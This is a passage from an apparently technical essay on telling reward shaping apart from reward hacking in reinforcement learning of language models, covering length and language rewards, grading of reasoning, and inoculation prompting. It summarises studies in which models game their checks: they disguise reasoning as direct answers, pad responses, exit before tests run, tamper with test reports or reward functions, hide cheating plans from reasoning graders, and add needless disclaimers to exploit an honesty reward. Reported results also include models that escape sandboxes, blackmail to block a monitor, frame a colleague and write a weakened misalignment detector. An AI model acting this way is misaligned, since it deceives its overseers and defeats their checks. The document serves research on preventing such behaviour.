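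They didn't predict the size of the loss. In the original experiment, the true score was 0.218 points lower with the reward for sufficient features than with the exact reward. With different software and several variations in model and precision, it was between 0.017 and 0.096 points lower. The loss appeared in all ten of these runs, but in three it was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiments cover one kind of task and no model above 4 billion parameters.

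Even an exact score can hide an exploit if it combines several quantities. On access rules from real software, the model that padded its explanations got the highest combined score of any model tested. Its explanations included nearly every relevant feature, which made up for the irrelevant ones. The padding was visible only in the separate figure for irrelevant features.

### From findings to a verdict

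A verdict of shaping or hacking applies to one reward term and the purpose the developers recorded for it. A verifier error becomes an exploit only when training makes the model produce more of the responses that the verifier wrongly rewards. Huang and colleagues found that a verifier wrongly rewarded single symbols, and this error became an exploit once the model learned to write them.

| Findings | Verdict | Next step |
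|---|---|---|
| The reward and the independent score rise together, and the new behaviour serves the recorded purpose | Intended effect | Keep the term until its planned end |
| The reward rises, the independent score doesn't, and the new behaviour raises the reward even when the content stays the same | Exploit | Replace the term and repeat the run several times with the old and new versions |
| Both scores rise, but part of the gain in reward disappears when an edit removes a feature that serves no purpose | Exploit alongside a real improvement | Stop rewarding the feature and measure what remains |
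| The verifier misgrades some responses, but the model doesn't produce more of those it wrongly accepts | Verifier error | Correct the verifier and keep watching for exploits |
| The reward rises and the independent score doesn't, but no edit explains the difference | Undecided | Read the disputed responses and test other features |
| Two independent standards disagree | Undecided | Have people grade a sample |
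| The verdict depends on a purpose that nobody recorded | Undecided | Give the verdict for each plausible purpose |

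## Rewards on length, language and visible reasoning

Some reward terms are hard to judge because the intended effect and the exploit differ only in degree. A response can be slightly or much longer than it needs to be, and a model that overshoots changes in the same direction as one that learns what the developers wanted. For these terms, developers have to decide how much of the effect they want and how much accuracy they would give up for it.

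### Paying for longer reasoning

Reasoning models often write longer responses as training goes on, and the extra steps often help. But the growth can also ruin a training run. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for length. Responses grew until many hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell.

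Yeo and colleagues replaced this reward with one that depends on length. Among correct responses, shorter ones earn more, so the model doesn't waste computation. Among wrong responses, longer ones earn more, so the model keeps working when it is unlikely to be right. Let $L$ be the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ the limit, and define

$$g(L) = \tfrac12\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

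which falls smoothly from 1 for an empty response to 0 at the limit. With their usual settings, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + g(L) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ -10\,g(L) & \text{if it is wrong,}\\ -10 & \text{if the response reaches the limit.}\end{cases}$$

A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but length affects the reward far more for wrong answers. As length increases from a quarter to three quarters of the limit, the reward for a correct answer falls from 1.85 to 1.15, while the reward for a wrong one rises from −8.54 to −1.46.

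This creates an incentive to pad. Suppose that the model answers correctly with probability $p$ and that extra text doesn't change $p$. Its average reward is then

$$p\,(1+g) - 10\,(1-p)\,g = p + (11p - 10)\,g.$$

If $p$ is below 10/11, or about 91 percent, the factor in front of $g$ is negative, so the model gets more reward by making $g$ small. It can do that with any text that stops before the limit.

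The cosine reward at first worked as Yeo and colleagues intended, with more stable lengths and training accuracy and better test scores. With more training, however, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they had counted as a sign that it was trying another approach. They observed that low training accuracy went with stronger pressure towards length and more repetition, as expected from the formula.

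### Penalties for repetition

To stop the padding, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated text. When a response repeats a sequence of 40 tokens, each token in the copy receives −0.05, or −2 in total. With a limit of about 14,300 tokens, 40 extra tokens can raise the reward for a wrong answer by at most 0.04, so copying text now lowers the total reward. The model trained with this penalty wrote shorter responses and did better on the tests.

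The repetition penalty worked best when it was applied close to the repetition. Yeo and colleagues gave the penalty its own discount factor, so that it mainly affected the repeated tokens and those shortly before them. On MATH-500, accuracy was 55.7 percent without discounting and 58.0 percent with a factor of 0.999. When they discounted the reward for correctness by a factor of 0.99, accuracy fell to 47.9 percent, below the 50.4 percent before reinforcement learning, and the model gave up on approaches too quickly. It also used "alternatively" more often, so a high count of that word isn't a reliable sign of good reasoning.

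A model can avoid a penalty for exact copies by repeating itself in other words. How much this matters depends on which answers earn the length reward. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose reward for an answer is cut to a tenth if the answer contains repetition. Its length reward applies only to correct answers, so padding a wrong answer earns no length reward.

### When a short wrong answer beats a long correct one

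The Kimi Team, in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), wanted shorter responses. Longer ones had improved its model's performance, but they cost more to generate, and people often don't like them. The team compared each response with the others for the same question. If response $i$ has length $\ell_i$, its brevity score is

$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The score runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives $b_i$. A wrong one receives $b_i$ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0, so a wrong answer can't gain from being short. The team multiplied the result by a weight $w$ and added it to the accuracy reward of 1 or 0.

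Suppose a group contains four responses. The table shows their total rewards for several weights. The last column is calculated without the rule that a wrong answer can't gain from brevity.

| Response | $w=0.5$ | $w=2$ | $w=3$ | $w=1.5$, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.13 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.38 |
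| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The longest correct response receives a reward of $1 - 0.5w$ and the shortest wrong response receives 0, so the wrong response scores higher once $w$ exceeds 2. Without the rule for wrong answers, the shortest wrong response would receive $0.5w$ and would score higher once $w$ exceeds 1.

Training can discourage the long correct solution before that point. Kimi's algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, and in this group the long correct response's reward falls below the mean at a weight of 1.6. If every response in a group is correct, the longest one's reward is below the mean at any positive weight. This is intended, because the model can evidently solve the question with less text. As with format rewards, GRPO would cancel the weight in such a group.

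On a question the model always gets wrong, the Kimi reward penalises the longer answers and the cosine reward penalises the shorter ones. A developer who wants to save computation can reasonably discourage 10,000-token failures, while one who wants the model to explore may need to allow them. However, the Kimi reward can teach a weak model to give up early, much as the brevity reward discussed above reduced a model to nine-token guesses.

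*Kimi k1.5* reports that the length penalty could slow down early training, so the team first trained without it and then applied it at a constant strength. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method by Su and Cardie that adjusts the penalty to the model's accuracy during training. To prevent reward hacking in general, the Kimi Team also removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, along with any question that a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. Removing these questions also makes a length penalty safer, because quick guesses then seldom earn the accuracy reward.

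Another option is to leave length alone until a response comes close to the limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, presented an openly released training system with a penalty of this kind. Swift's *DAPO*, a documentation page for a training framework, gives the formula as

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}},\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max},\\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } L > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

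With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a cache of 4,000, a response of 12,000 tokens loses nothing and one of 14,000 loses 0.5. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the penalty can at most cancel the reward for a correct response, so a correct response never scores below a short wrong one. But the penalty does not train the model to shorten a 12,000-token response to an easy question.

### Deleting text that adds nothing

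Length is only a proxy for what developers dislike about long responses. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLORE* that length rewards can't distinguish useful steps from repetition, illegible passages and further exploration after the model has found the answer. They use a second language model to delete such passages from correct responses. If the edited response still passes the correctness check, they pair it with the original and train the model being trained to prefer the edited version. The method is used alongside ordinary reinforcement learning and works with or without a length penalty.

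Wu and colleagues tested two models on five maths benchmarks. The table gives unweighted averages of their results for accuracy and response length.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.2%, 3,081 tokens | 43.8%, 963 tokens |
| GRPO with CLORE | 52.3%, 2,460 tokens | 45.7%, 597 tokens |
| DAPO with its length penalty | 53.0%, 2,461 tokens | 33.3%, 605 tokens |
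| DAPO with its length penalty and CLORE | 51.3%, 1,966 tokens | 44.0%, 568 tokens |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results support the argument. GRPO with CLORE produced responses about as long as those from DAPO alone, but the model trained with CLORE was 12 points more accurate. For the DeepSeek model, DAPO alone reached the same length as GRPO with CLORE and was slightly more accurate. Adding CLORE to DAPO then shortened the responses by another fifth and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. DAPO differs from GRPO in more than its length penalty. Wu and colleagues also sampled only one response per problem, so small differences mean little.

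A developer can still use the three kinds of deletion to examine a length reward. If a model's responses have become longer, removing the repetition and the text after the answer shows how much of the added length could be useful work.

### Thinking in the mode for not thinking

A hybrid reasoning model can think first or answer directly, which saves computation on easy questions. Developers can teach it to choose by rewarding correct direct answers more than correct answers that follow thinking. In AutoThink, an earlier method, a direct answer gets 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, while an answer that follows thinking gets 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The prompt ends with an opening think tag, and the program classifies a response as direct if it begins with the closing tag.

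*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can exploit this check. The model closes the think tag immediately, which puts the response in the direct mode, and then reasons at length anyway. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time when it reasons and 60 percent when it doesn't. Its average rewards are as follows.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Average reward |
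|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the thinking mode | 90% | 0.9 |
| Answers directly without reasoning | 60% | 0.8 |
| Closes the tag, then reasons | 90% | 1.7 |

The disguised reasoning gets nearly twice as much reward as the same reasoning in the proper mode. The disguise increases the reward whenever the model is right more than half the time. The reward can also favor honest direct answers that are less accurate than answers reached by thinking. If thinking leads to 90 percent accuracy, a direct answer receives more reward from 63.3 percent accuracy upwards, a loss of up to about 27 points. Developers might not want to lose that much accuracy even if no model ever exploited the tag.

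Gan and colleagues tested the model from AutoThink's first training stage on AIME 2024. Its direct responses averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking responses averaged 11,976. They also trained a model with the same reward and looked for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in its direct responses on three other benchmarks. The share containing such words rose from 3.9 percent at step 100 to 17.9 percent at step 300 and 94.2 percent at step 500.

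To address this, Gan and colleagues limit the length of direct answers, with a separate limit for each question because a direct solution to a competition problem may need more tokens than a long deliberation about 1 + 1. When the model thinks first, it writes a clean solution after the closing tag, which should be about as long as a direct answer. The limit is twice the average length of these solutions in the group, or 1,000 tokens if no response in the group used the thinking mode. A direct response within the limit earns 2 or −1 as before, and one over the limit earns −2 even if it is correct.

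For example, if the solutions after thinking have 400, 500 and 600 tokens, the limit is 1,000 tokens. A direct response of 900 tokens that shows its steps can earn 2, and one of 3,000 tokens loses 2. The factor of two is a judgement about where a written solution ends and hidden deliberation begins, and another developer could reasonably choose 1.5 or 3.

With this reward, thinking words appeared in 5.1 percent of direct responses at step 500. The reward depends on length and not on those words, so this evidence is fairly independent of it, although a model could deliberate briefly without using them. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 37.0 to 41.0 percent, while average response length fell 54 percent, from 12,736 to 5,893 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, which weren't part of the training, responses were also about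 half as long, and accuracy fell from 36.9 to 35.9 percent.

Most of the saving, however, came from shorter thinking rather than direct answers. On AIME 2024, the trained model answered directly only 1.7 percent of the time, yet its average response was about half as long as before. The reward has no term for shorter thinking, which probably resulted from the limit of about 16,000 tokens during training. The original model averaged 16,865 tokens on AIME 2024, so the limit would have cut off many of its attempts at hard problems before they reached an answer. Yeo and colleagues point out that such a limit acts as a length penalty even when the reward doesn't include one.

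### A known and accepted cost

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. When DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The count covers the reasoning, and DeepSeek added the result directly to the final reward. In an ablation, DeepSeek compared training with and without this language reward and found that the reward slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, which refers to its Supplementary B.6 for the experiment.

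The reward term raised training reward and lowered accuracy, which also happens when a model hacks a reward. But DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning as well as right answers. It knew how the term improved readability and roughly how much it reduced accuracy, and it preferred the result. As in the example of policies A and B, this is not reward hacking if R* includes readability at the value DeepSeek gave it.

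The size of the accuracy loss still matters. If a correct answer earns 1 and the language reward has the same weight, raising the share of target-language words from 90 to 100 percent adds as much reward as 10 points of accuracy. The total reward would therefore rise even if accuracy fell by 9 points. A team willing to give up only 2 points for that improvement should regard a 9-point loss as hacking of the combined reward, even if all the reasoning is readable.

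The verdict would also change if the model earned the language reward without its reasoning becoming easier to follow. The formula measures the share of the reasoning that is in English, so a single English word between the tags scores as high as a full page of English. A model could drop the reasoning it finds easier to do in Chinese, or surround it with English filler. Either change would raise the share without helping a reader. A developer can check for this by asking people who read the reasoning whether they can follow how the model reached its answer.

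An exploit doesn't become reward shaping just because developers accept it. Suppose a team notices its model padding responses to earn a length reward, but releases the model anyway because another training run would be too expensive. The team has accepted the padding, but it is still an unfixed mistake that doesn't serve the purpose of the length reward. DeepSeek's case is different because the developers accepted lower accuracy to get something they wanted.

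If a team expects a reward term to reduce accuracy, the written record described earlier also needs to state the largest loss the team would accept. The team needs a comparison run without the term to find out whether the loss stayed below that limit. Without that run, it doesn't know how much accuracy it gave up, so it can't have knowingly accepted the loss.

### Grading the reasoning itself

A language reward affects how the reasoning reads. Developers can also reward or penalise its content, for instance by having a grader model lower the score when the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. Penalising unwanted thoughts can teach the model being trained to hide them without changing its behaviour, which removes the evidence people would need to notice that behaviour.

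As of September 2026, OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in R1's training, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for safety scored the entire response, including the reasoning, to find harmful content there as well.

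Both approaches to safety have a drawback. If the grader sees only the answer, harmful text in the reasoning goes unpunished, which matters if users can read it. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless reasoning before a harmful answer. A developer can check for this by measuring separately what the reasoning says and what the response does. Suppose that before training, 10 percent of responses cheat, and the reasoning admits it in nearly all of them. If cheating and admissions both fall to 1 percent of responses, the penalty has worked. If admissions fall to 1 percent but 10 percent of responses still cheat, the model has learned to hide its plan, and the penalty has made cheating harder to detect without reducing it.

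Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the direct pressure on it, because under GRPO a reward for the final answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Methods that edit the reasoning apply direct pressure even when their purpose is harmless. An editor that deletes irrelevant passages, as in CLORE, might also delete a remark that the model is guessing, and training would then teach the model to leave such remarks out.

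## How permission to take a shortcut changes what the model learns

The verdicts so far on whether a behaviour is shaping or hacking depend on what the developers wanted, but their intentions don't affect the training update. If two teams train the same model on identical prompts, responses and rewards, they get the same result, even if one team intended the rewarded behaviour and the other considers it an exploit. The distinction between shaping and hacking might therefore seem irrelevant to what the model learns.

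Developers can convey their intentions through the prompt, which may forbid a shortcut, allow it or not mention it. Training makes a rewarded response more likely in the context of that prompt. One hypothesis is that rewarding a shortcut that seems to violate the instructions teaches the model a broad lesson, such as breaking rules when that earns reward, while rewarding the same shortcut with permission would teach a narrower one, such as using the freedom a prompt gives. In inoculation prompting, which relies on this idea, developers add the permission to the prompt during training and remove it afterwards.

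### The same code, requested openly

The hypothesis grew out of experiments with insecure code, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises. In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the examples contained any of this. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. Betley and the other researchers found no such spread when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

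These models imitated fixed examples, so no reward was involved. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a news report on the study, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model could cheat by writing a program that exited with a success code before the tests ran, used an object that counts as equal to anything, or changed the test report to show a pass.

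The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After further training on human feedback, it behaved well in chat but not in programming tasks.

Anthropic also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task. Strict warnings against reward hacking led to the most misalignment, and prompts that allowed it led to the least. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public.

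### Two replications with different results

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern with an open model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made wrong so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt contained hints about shortcuts, such as exiting early or writing the expected outputs directly into the program. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training.

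Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores to see whether the cheating had spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Eight came from an automated auditor that looks for misbehaviour such as deceiving users. The other two came from a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it from being introduced, and a test where it could frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher means worse. When Jose and Stastny added to the prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as low as models that had never learned to.

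In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using the same three shortcuts as Anthropic. The prompt described the shortcuts and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most settings, but their wider misbehaviour was patchy, and the largest model hardly changed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 27 percent of trials and tried to disrupt the monitor in 7 percent. On the general questions from the insecure-code study, it gave misaligned answers only 1.2 percent of the time.

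Golechha and colleagues also trained the smallest model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. Permission had no clear benefit, and models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates in the blackmail and framing tests. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because each prompt was tested in only one run. Also, if cheating causes little wider misbehaviour in a model, permission can't reduce it much. Golechha and colleagues suspect that weaker open models may not associate reward hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does.

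### A format reward beside an exploit

The reward in these runs also included a deliberate format term. A response earned 1 for using thinking tags properly, and another 4 if the program also passed the tests.

| Response | Format reward | Test reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, honest solution that passes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tags, shortcut that passes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tags, program fails | 1 | 0 | 1 |
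| No tags, program would pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training reinforced both the tags and the shortcut. The developers wanted the tags but had asked the model not to take the shortcut. If every rewarded departure from ordinary behaviour caused misalignment, the tags should have contributed too.

Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way but with the shortcuts disabled. These controls could still earn the format reward. Most of the models that learned to cheat misbehaved more in the blackmail and framing tests than the controls did. The format reward cannot explain this difference, because it was present in both groups. One control did drift slightly towards misalignment, even without the shortcuts.

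With a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, some models cheated while the text between their tags described an honest attempt to solve the problem. If the tags are meant to let people follow the reasoning, this also exploits the format reward, and it is harder to spot than an empty block. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim to have shown that the penalty was the cause.

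### Permission given before training

A permission in the prompt affects only the training runs that include it. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether a model could be taught beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable, to protect it during later training that its developers don't control. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as invented articles, that describe reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained the Llama model on these documents and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

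With the documents, the model described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view when challenged, and approved of its own cheating responses more often. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the highest score in the five runs without the documents was 0.36. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model behave worse in the blackmail test. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

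A second set of documents worked as intended. It linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcome decides whether it is right. Training on both these documents and the flawed tests made the model give consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements much more often. Neither had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns from ordinary text.

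The experiment covers one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might work better. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on asking a model whether a shortcut is acceptable, because it can answer yes and still generalise from the shortcut as if it were wrongdoing.

### When a prohibition speeds up the shortcut

Warnings can also affect how quickly a model finds a shortcut. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that offers hosted training, describes small models that wrote short texts under constraints such as avoiding commas. Part of the reward was hidden and depended only on whether the text contained the word "silver". With $w$ as the weight of the hidden part, the training reward was

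$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The table shows the step at which the use of "silver" took off under three prompts.

| Added to the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

Prime Intellect presents this as evidence that telling a model not to hack can have the opposite effect. But the prompt banned the topic of metals, and Prime Intellect itself suggests that mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely. A ban on cheating would not have prompted the word in this way. The explanation fits another of Prime Intellect's experiments, in which words that the model already used more often became common sooner. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.56 percent of stories before training,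 reached half of them after 18 steps, while "copper", at 0.31 percent, took 45.

The order of the prompts also differs between the two models, and changes unrelated to permission had as large an effect on how many steps it took for "silver" to reach half of the responses. It took 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every visible constraint to earn any visible reward, and 77 with seven constraints and partial credit. When the model can't improve on the legitimate task, it can learn only from the hidden reward.

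Golechha and colleagues found that the model took longest to learn to cheat when the prompt forbade it. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about warnings, which concerned how far misbehaviour spread after the model had learned to cheat. A warning can delay cheating and still make the misbehaviour spread further once cheating is rewarded.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* noted that models can learn to cheat even when their responses are graded correctly. One possible reason is that GRPO reinforces all of a successful response, including any reasoning about how to fool the tests that the model did before solving the problem honestly.

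### Training on known loopholes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what happened when real tasks used to train Claude Mythos Preview contained loopholes. The model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

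To see what would happen without such precautions, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

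However, Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog essay, points out that the model was no worse than the ordinary version on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. This comes close to the reward seeker described at the start, which cares about its score for its own sake. The insecure-code models, by contrast, misbehaved in ordinary conversation.

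Anthropic's account doesn't compare training with and without permission to take shortcuts. It supports the claim that rewarded shortcuts spread, but doesn't show whether a different prompt would have limited the spread. The 80 environments were also selected for their flaws, so they exposed the model to far more loopholes than normal training would.

### Does permission make the shortcut stick?

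One objection to inoculation prompting is that it encourages the behaviour developers want to avoid. A model with permission to take a shortcut will try it more often, so training can reinforce it more often. If a model takes the shortcut in one response out of a thousand, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight responses will contain the shortcut. If permission raises the rate to one in ten, 57 percent of groups will. Golechha and colleagues did find that the model learned to cheat fastest when the prompt asked for it.

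In use, the important measure is how often the model cheats after the developers remove the permission. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, measured this for several interventions on the same task. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. It returned a solution and a test, and earned full reward if its solution passed its own test. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier problem. An automated monitor detected only tests that always pass.

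Their own method, GRAFT, adds two removable sets of parameters to the model. Both are active while the model writes its responses. If the monitor flags a response, the update changes only the "forget" set. Otherwise it changes both. The developers delete the forget set after training. They also train the model without that set on separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat, so that it works well after the deletion.

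| Intervention | Reward for a shortcut the monitor detects | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full | Tests that always pass in most responses |
| Penalty | Reduced | About 26%, by removing the rule on numbers |
| Inoculation prompt, later removed | Full | Less than with no intervention, but still present |
| GRAFT without separating the updates | Full | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Full | Close to zero |

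The penalty eliminated every shortcut the monitor could detect. A developer who relied on that monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated, when it had only changed its method. With GRAFT, a detected shortcut still earns full reward, so training doesn't favour undetected ones. The share of problems the final model solved in a version of the task that didn't allow cheating was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

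The row on inoculation prompting is the most relevant to the objection. The model given permission to cheat did so less than the model trained without any intervention, so permission didn't strengthen the shortcut here. But it still cheated, and it did worse at the real task than the model trained with GRAFT. When only half of the prompts allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well. Ward and colleagues had chosen the best of several inoculation prompts, so a first attempt might do worse. The experiments also use small models and simple monitors, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a shorter account on Anthropic's research blog. The comparison doesn't test whether cheating on the task spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour.

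Dubiński and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that permission hides the wider misbehaviour instead of preventing it. They tested several ways of reducing emergent misalignment, repeating the usual tests with prompts that resembled the training data. One way was to dilute insecure code with harmless conversations. After training on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

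Inoculation prompts had a similar effect. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the permission they had seen in training. Harmless prompts of a similar form could trigger the misbehaviour, and so could prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on insecure code requested for educational purposes had seemed safe in the original study, but it caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. A user who tells such a model not to cheat might therefore trigger the misbehaviour that the permission was meant to prevent.

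All of these models learned from fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. The effect was generally weaker, but still present, when the examples came from the model itself or contained reasoning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models has both features, so the risk there is probably smaller than in the main experiments. A developer who uses inoculation prompting should still test the final model with prompts that omit the permission, prompts worded similarly to it, and prompts that explicitly ban the shortcut.

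### Is a permitted shortcut intended?

Suppose a team can't fix its tests in time, so it tells the model during training that exploiting them is allowed. Since the team has permitted the shortcut and expects to see it, one could argue that the shortcut is now intended and no longer counts as hacking.

But allowing an exploit doesn't make it useful to the team, just as accepting padded responses didn't make the padding useful. The team still wants working programs, and a program that exits early doesn't work. The team doesn't value the shortcut if it would repair the tests when doing so took no time or money.

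Permission changes whether the model is gaming its task. If the prompt states that passing the tests is the only goal and that any method is allowed, a model that exits early still exploits the training reward, but it isn't gaming the task as stated.

Under the formal definitions, whether this counts as reward shaping or reward hacking depends on where the team measures. In this invented example, R* is the share of programs that work, and the starting model performs equally well with and without the permission.

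| | Programs that pass the tests | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| After training, with permission in the prompt | 100% | 5% |
| After training, without permission | 37% | 35% |

On the training prompts, the reward rises while R* falls. This is a conflict under Skalse and colleagues' definition, and it is also hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition because R* falls below the starting model's level. On prompts without the permission, both rise, so the deployed model is better than the starting model by the team's own standard. If the team has looked for misbehaviour elsewhere, it can truthfully report that its model hacked the reward in training and that the hacking did little harm in use.

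A team that actually wants to discover loopholes might reward the model for breaking tests, collect the methods and use them to write better tests. The shortcut then serves the purpose of the reward, so R* should give it a positive value. This doesn't hold if the team only tells the model that it wants to find loopholes and never looks at them.

Whether developers intended a behaviour is therefore a separate question from whether the prompt allowed it, and the hypothesis about generalisation concerns what the prompt allowed. It implies that deliberate shaping could also teach a model to ignore instructions. If developers want long answers and reward length, but the prompt includes an instruction to be brief, the model earns reward by disobeying. None of these experiments tests such a case, but developers can avoid the conflict by writing prompts that request the behaviour they reward.
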